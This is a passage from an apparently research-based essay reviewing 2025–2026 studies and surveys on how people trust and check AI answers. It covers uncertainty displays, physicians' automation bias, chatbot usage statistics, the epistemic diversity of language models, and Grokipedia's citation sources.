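The doubts that models express without prompting are not much more informative. Developers publish rules for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but these describe intended behavior, and only tests can show actual behavior. In the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Together with the paper's other figures, these rates imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. A user who rejected every hedged answer would avoid 11 of those errors, lose 6 right answers, and still accept 33 wrong ones. Some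 of the questions left out necessary context, which probably made errors more common than in everyday use. Models rarely pointed out the missing context before answering.

Showing people numerical uncertainty did not improve their accuracy in an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The experiment gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw uncertain words shaded in red, a third saw a diagram with a separate score for each argument for and against the answer, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than showing scores. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people relied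 less on a model's wrong answers when the model began them with "I'm not sure, but", although an impersonal phrase was less effective.

Two of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested had unwanted effects. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the diagram clicked links about 43% less than people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web about 28% less. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. The diagram included arguments against the answer, so presenting opposing views may also discourage checking, because readers may feel that they have already checked if the same AI writes both sides.

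Drawing on several AI systems worked better for doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors trained in using AI work through six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

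The doctors received all this information together, so the trial cannot show which part helped. The trial is still encouraging, because *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had found that training alone did not protect doctors from flawed advice. But three models that had all learned the textbook view of the kidney protein would probably give the chatbot's mistake a green light.

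### Rival intermediaries and better tools

If AI systems are likely to share a mistake, people need other sources that are free to disagree. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, proposes relying on competing human intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, who carry information from researchers to the public. They would criticise each other's claims publicly, and an AI system would be another participant rather than the judge.

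The paper mainly opposes using AI to filter misinformation, and argues that the designers of such a filter face a circular problem. To know that the filter is reliable, they must already know which claims are misinformation, which requires having used a reliable process to identify them. Training the filter on expert consensus does not solve this, because consensus changes and is sometimes wrong. A filter trained that way would probably flag the kidney paper. Human intermediaries also know their audiences, so they can explain why a claim is false in terms that a particular group will accept.

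The paper concedes that bad intermediaries can win trust by the same methods as good ones, which it calls the symmetry problem. It answers that there is usually no neutral test for telling them apart, and that pretending to have one is worse than continuing to argue. That may be acceptable for a disputed finding, but it is less reassuring for a parent who has to decide this week whether to vaccinate a child. The proposal also needs intermediaries who do their own checking. The journalist in the kidney story was supposed to be one, but she dropped the story because of what the chatbot told her.

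AI could also help people reason instead of replacing their reasoning. Yang and colleagues call for changes to AI systems, to the ways people interact with them, and to institutions and incentives. The trial by Everett and colleagues offers some of the best evidence that design matters. Their system gave the doctor a table of possible diagnoses, showing who had suggested each one and the evidence for and against it. Doctors who used it scored 7 to 10 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model does not seem to explain the improvement.

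The table may have helped mainly by persuading doctors to accept good advice, rather than by making them better at catching errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above either group of doctors who used it, though the differences could be due to chance. When doctors revised their own answers after consulting the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

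### What extra checking costs

The main objection to making people check is that they can miss out on accurate help. How much they lose depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the suggestions in the student experiment were flawed, a far higher error rate than most people would tolerate from a chatbot.

Suppose a prompt to give reasons stops people from accepting 24 of every 100 wrong answers, as it did for the students, but also makes them reject 5 of every 100 right answers that they would otherwise have accepted. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the prompt prevents 120 errors and makes people reject 25 right answers. If only 20 are wrong, it prevents about 5 errors and makes people reject 49 right answers. The prompt could still be worthwhile then if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as may be the case in medicine. But people won't write a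 justification for every answer about a recipe, and if they have to do it too often, they will probably start typing anything.

It would be more sensible to ask for extra checking only where an error is likely, but those answers are hard to identify. A model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, and a model trained on forty years of reviews on the kidney protein may show no uncertainty at all. A warning that appeared whenever a recent paper contradicted the answer might work better, because it would not depend on the model's confidence. However, many of the papers that triggered it would be wrong, and none of these trials tested such a warning.

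## Usage records, surveys and the sameness of AI answers

The experiments measured what people do with an AI's answer after they see it. Surveys and traffic records give a rough idea of how often people get answers from AI, whose systems they use, and how AI compares with their other sources. The most useful surveys come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and cover only the United States.

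### How many people get information from AI

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 51% said yes, up from 33% in August 2024. The earlier survey asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so it also counted people who had tried one and stopped. Growth was therefore probably larger than 18 points, though it may have slowed, since the figure was already 49% in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), about a quarter of users relied on chatbots daily, or roughly one American adult in eight. Searching for information was the main use.

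More people are seeing AI answers they didn't ask for. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults said in August 2026 that they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Pew's survey counted people who had noticed a summary, whether or not they read or believed it.

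Far fewer people use chatbots for particular kinds of information. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. But 65% never did, and only 1% said they preferred to get news this way. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections.

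Health is the closest of these topics to the kidney story. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* describes a Pew survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025, in which 22% said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85% for doctors and other healthcare providers, 60% for major health websites, 46% for news organisations and 45% for government health agencies. The survey is over a year old, and the share using chatbots has probably risen since. Even so, most people who consulted a chatbot must also have used other sources, so chatbots were far from Americans' only source of health information. None of these surveys covered where people go to check whether a scientific claim is true.

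### Which systems people use, and whether they open the sources

Worldwide counts are larger but harder to interpret. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes an industry report that put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month. Its compilers stopped comparing AI with search engines because they could no longer do so reliably. Like OpenAI's count of its users, the total covers every kind of request.

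There is little good evidence on how this use divides among companies. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits*, a blog post by locaihost_data (2026), uses estimates from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic. By these estimates, in September 2026 ChatGPT sent more visitors than any other chatbot to 91% of the 1,000 most popular websites. Its market share could still be well below 91%. If it sent 40% of the chatbot visitors to every site and three rivals sent 20% each, it would come first at all 1,000. The estimates also leave out people who read an answer without clicking a link. ChatGPT very probably leads the chatbots, but Google may reach more people, because its summaries appear in ordinary searches.

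Chatbots supplied only 0.52% of all visits to those 1,000 sites, while ordinary search results supplied 28 times as many. Research, government and reference sites got a larger share of their visits from chatbots than other sites did, so some people follow an answer to a serious source.

How often people click links depends partly on how a company displays them. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025), the Pew study in which people clicked less when an AI summary appeared, used browsing data from March 2025, so it may already be out of date. *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT presents links on 7 May 2026, and that visits from ChatGPT to other websites rose by 157% overnight and stayed at that level. Greater curiosity is very unlikely to explain such a sudden rise, and many of the extra clicks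 went to companies' home pages, so they are weak evidence that people had started checking what ChatGPT told them.

*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT skipped the web search for most answers to people who used the free version without logging in, which left them no sources to check. When it did cite sources in the United States, government health agencies, research sites and regulators had become more prominent and general explainers less so. That change should make answers about established medicine more reliable, but it would help the kidney laboratory only if the research sites included the laboratory's own paper.

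### Whom people say they trust

Americans who use chatbots for health information seem to value them more for convenience than for authority. In the October 2025 survey, only 18% of these users rated the information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found chatbots very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive. Healthcare providers were rated highest of the seven sources on Pew's list. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of respondents to Pew's June 2026 survey were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Most respondents wanted a human to review the AI's work.

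People who get news from chatbots show some wariness too. In Haner's figures, 57% of them said they came across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, although they could only report errors they thought they had noticed.

The seven health sources did not include scientists, and the other Pew surveys did not compare scientists with AI either, so it is unclear whether the public would believe a chatbot over a scientist who disagreed with it. The German experiment on vaccination arguments comes closer to testing this, but its chatbot agreed with the authorities. Surveys also measure opinions about chatbots in general, and someone with a low opinion of them may still accept a particular answer.

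Trust also varies with what people already believe. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Differences between participants mattered most to how credible they found the claims and the answers. Credibility was higher among people who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. These are correlations, but they do not suggest that the public defers uniformly to ChatGPT.

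### Could AI weaken the authority of experts?

Lionel Page expects AI to make authority easier to challenge. In economics, a firm has market power when it can escape some competition, for example when customers cannot easily compare its products with those of its rivals. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) argues that experts have "intellectual market power" for the same reason. Most listeners cannot check a technical claim, so an expert can win attention and influence with poor work. AI makes checking easier, because anyone with a phone can now ask a knowledgeable assistant that explains the jargon and whose answers don't depend on the expert's rank.

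Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 in 2020. In his first study, Raoult did not assign the treatment at random and excluded several treated patients with poor outcomes from the final analysis. His second study had 80 treated patients and no control group. Raoult often answered critics by pointing to his own expertise. Page asked ChatGPT whether the drug worked and got a clear answer in plain English. He concedes that language models are not politically neutral, but he is optimistic that they will let laypeople judge a claim by its content.

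To a layperson, though, the head of the kidney laboratory looks much like Raoult, because both are scientists whose claims contradict the accepted view. A chatbot that repeats the accepted view will reject both claims, including her correct one. To judge both correctly, it has to examine the studies and identify that only Raoult's were badly designed. Hydroxychloroquine was also an easy question for ChatGPT, because Page asked about it six years later, when large trials had settled the matter. Asking in March 2020, before those trials, would have been a fairer test.

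Page's argument also leaves open who gains the power that experts lose. A reader who cannot evaluate Raoult's studies cannot fully evaluate ChatGPT's summary of them either. By Page's definition, this gives ChatGPT's maker some market power, unless readers can easily compare the chatbot's answer with others.

A survey by Use.AI, a company with an interest in the result, offers weak evidence that the change Page predicts has already begun. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession"* (2026) reports that 53% of the 15,428 respondents used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agreed, and 46% thought professional credentials now carried less weight. The article does not explain how the company chose the respondents. The 53% figure is implausible for American adults in general, since only 51% of them use chatbots for any purpose.

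### How many different claims a model makes

Asking a second chatbot is a useful check only if it might give a different answer. Researchers have begun to measure epistemic diversity, the range of valid claims, explanations and approaches that a source offers. In the largest study, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025.

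Wright and colleagues asked each model about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, in 200 different ways. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of claims in each group, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose a model makes four different claims about the kidney protein. If it makes them equally often, D is 4. If 85% of its statements repeat the textbook claim and the other three claims get 5% each, D is only 1.8. A claim that the model rarely makes therefore adds little to D.

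For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the same method to the text of up to 40 top Google results for each topic. A statistical model fitted to all the scores gives these averages:

| Source of the claims | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| Language model answering from memory | 940 |
| Language model given web documents | about 1,600 |
| Web pages from a simple search | about 3,110 |

Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four families tested, and the gains were largest for two of the most recent models, Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the prediction that AI answers will keep narrowing. But every model was still less diverse than the web search. GPT-5 had the highest diversity score of the models, at 2,621, and the search pages were at least 18.7% more diverse than its answers. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was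 too small to capture their full variety.

Few people read 40 web pages, however. A patient who opens two search results may see fewer claims than one who reads a long chatbot answer. The measure also counts false claims as diversity. Small models scored higher than large ones, possibly because large models memorise more, but some of the small models' extra variety may be mistakes.

The gain from web documents varied by country and was larger where the documents were more varied. In another comparison, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition for five of eight countries, and no country showed a statistically significant difference in the other direction. A discovery that researchers had discussed mainly in a language other than English might therefore be harder to find.

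All the topics had well-developed Wikipedia articles, and all the historical events took place before any model's training cutoff, so the study cannot show whether newer models are more likely to mention a recent finding. It also scored each model separately, so two models with the same score could make the same claims or entirely different ones.

### Several companies, similar answers

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, got a less encouraging result by looking at the main answer a model chose. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to write about well-known people in six professions. In ten attempts at the same request, a model typically named two to four different people. For physicists, the usual choice was Einstein. All the models' answers combined covered only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending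 on the profession. When asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models kept giving Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 others.

An AI can reasonably give everyone the same answer when they ask for a famous physicist, such as Einstein, or for a proof of a theorem. But if every student in a class asks it the same essay question, they may all hand in the same essay.

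These findings are compatible with those of Wright and colleagues. An essay about Einstein contains many separate claims, so newer models may vary the details more while still choosing Einstein. For the kidney patient, the main answer matters more than the details, so ten differently worded answers that all call the protein harmless are no better than one.

It is less clear whether different companies' models choose the same answers. A 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues called this worry the "artificial hivemind". According to Kirsten and colleagues, the paper examined open-ended questions from WildChat, the collection of real conversations also used to test the lock-in hypothesis, and found that models gave answers with similar meanings. Kirsten and colleagues agree that models give a narrow range of answers, but they found that different models favoured different names and proofs.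 They also point out that a similarity score can miss differences in content. For example, admiring essays about Einstein and Marie Curie might score as very similar, although they describe different people.

Several AI providers therefore probably count as more than one independent source, but as fewer than the number of providers. Their answers differ most on questions where several answers are common in the written record. When one answer dominates that record, as the textbook view of the kidney protein does, they will probably all give it, so their agreement should not add much to a reader's confidence.

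Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Kirsten and colleagues followed up with "Can you suggest a different person?", every model produced more valid names than when they repeated the original request. A patient who asked what else might cause the disease would similarly have a better chance of hearing about the new finding. But pressing a model for alternatives can also produce errors. In some of these tests, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small model, were invalid.

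### A mix of models that learn from each other

Models could become more alike if they are trained on each other's writing. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether it is better to have one model or several when this happens. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, trained each copy on its share and had it generate new text. They then pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process ten times. They measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

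A single model did best at first, because it had all the original text to learn from. After a few rounds it deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, but 16 did best in a test with a larger model and more text. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text in each round reduced but did not remove the advantage of having several models.

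This supports the idea that variety among models slows collapse, but competition between today's chatbots may not provide the same protection. The models in the experiment started with separate pieces of text, whereas rival companies train their models on much of the same web, so the result is better evidence for using specialised models than for using several general ones. Part of the benefit also came from giving each model less machine-written text per round. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

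### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can change an article and argue about it in public.

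Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, compared the sources in 1,000 pairs of articles, using versions from September 2026. Wikipedia averaged 34 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia 22. News and academic works together made up 70% of Wikipedia's citations. Academic works alone accounted for about 27%, against roughly 10% in Grokipedia, which made more use of think tanks, campaign groups, company publications and posts by private individuals. The academic share in the average article was lower in Grokipedia for every broad subject:

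| Subject | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and medicine | 35% | 25% |
| History and society | 36% | 14% |
| Geography | 29% | 12% |
| Culture | 14% | under 5% |

The gap was smaller in science than in history, but only 73 of the 1,000 pairs were about science, technology or medicine. All the articles were also among the most heavily edited on Wikipedia, where volunteers may be unusually strict about sources.

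*What did Elon change?* (2025), an earlier analysis of Grokipedia at its launch, used Wikipedia's ratings of sources. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 12.7% of citations in Wikipedia and 7.7% in Grokipedia. Sources they consider generally unreliable made up 2.9% and 5.4% respectively. The comparison favours Wikipedia because its editors wrote the ratings.

These studies show that the two encyclopedias rely on different institutions for their claims, but not that Grokipedia is less accurate, since a company report can be more accurate than a journal article. Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not check whether the citations supported the text, and they stress that their results do not show how far readers trust either encyclopedia. The kidney laboratory would not necessarily do better on Wikipedia, where editors following the guideline on medical sources would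 prefer reviews to single studies, but its supporters could see who had rejected the paper and why.

Grokipedia also shows a feedback loop on a very small scale. In September 2026, 29 of the 1,000 articles cited Grokipedia itself, 269 times in all. None of the 69 articles in a smaller sample from November 2025 did so. If Grok uses its earlier articles as evidence, an error repeated from one article in another could appear to have independent support.

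So far, though, Grokipedia is a minor source even for other AI systems. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a marketing article, quotes a count by the search analytics firm Ahrefs of 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to 1. Grokipedia also hasn't driven people away from Wikipedia, at least in the 1.4 million biographies that Leung and Strumpf studied. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues' summary of that study, Wikipedia pages with a Grokipedia counterpart went on to attract more readers and more human editing, and editing increased more where the two versions differed more.
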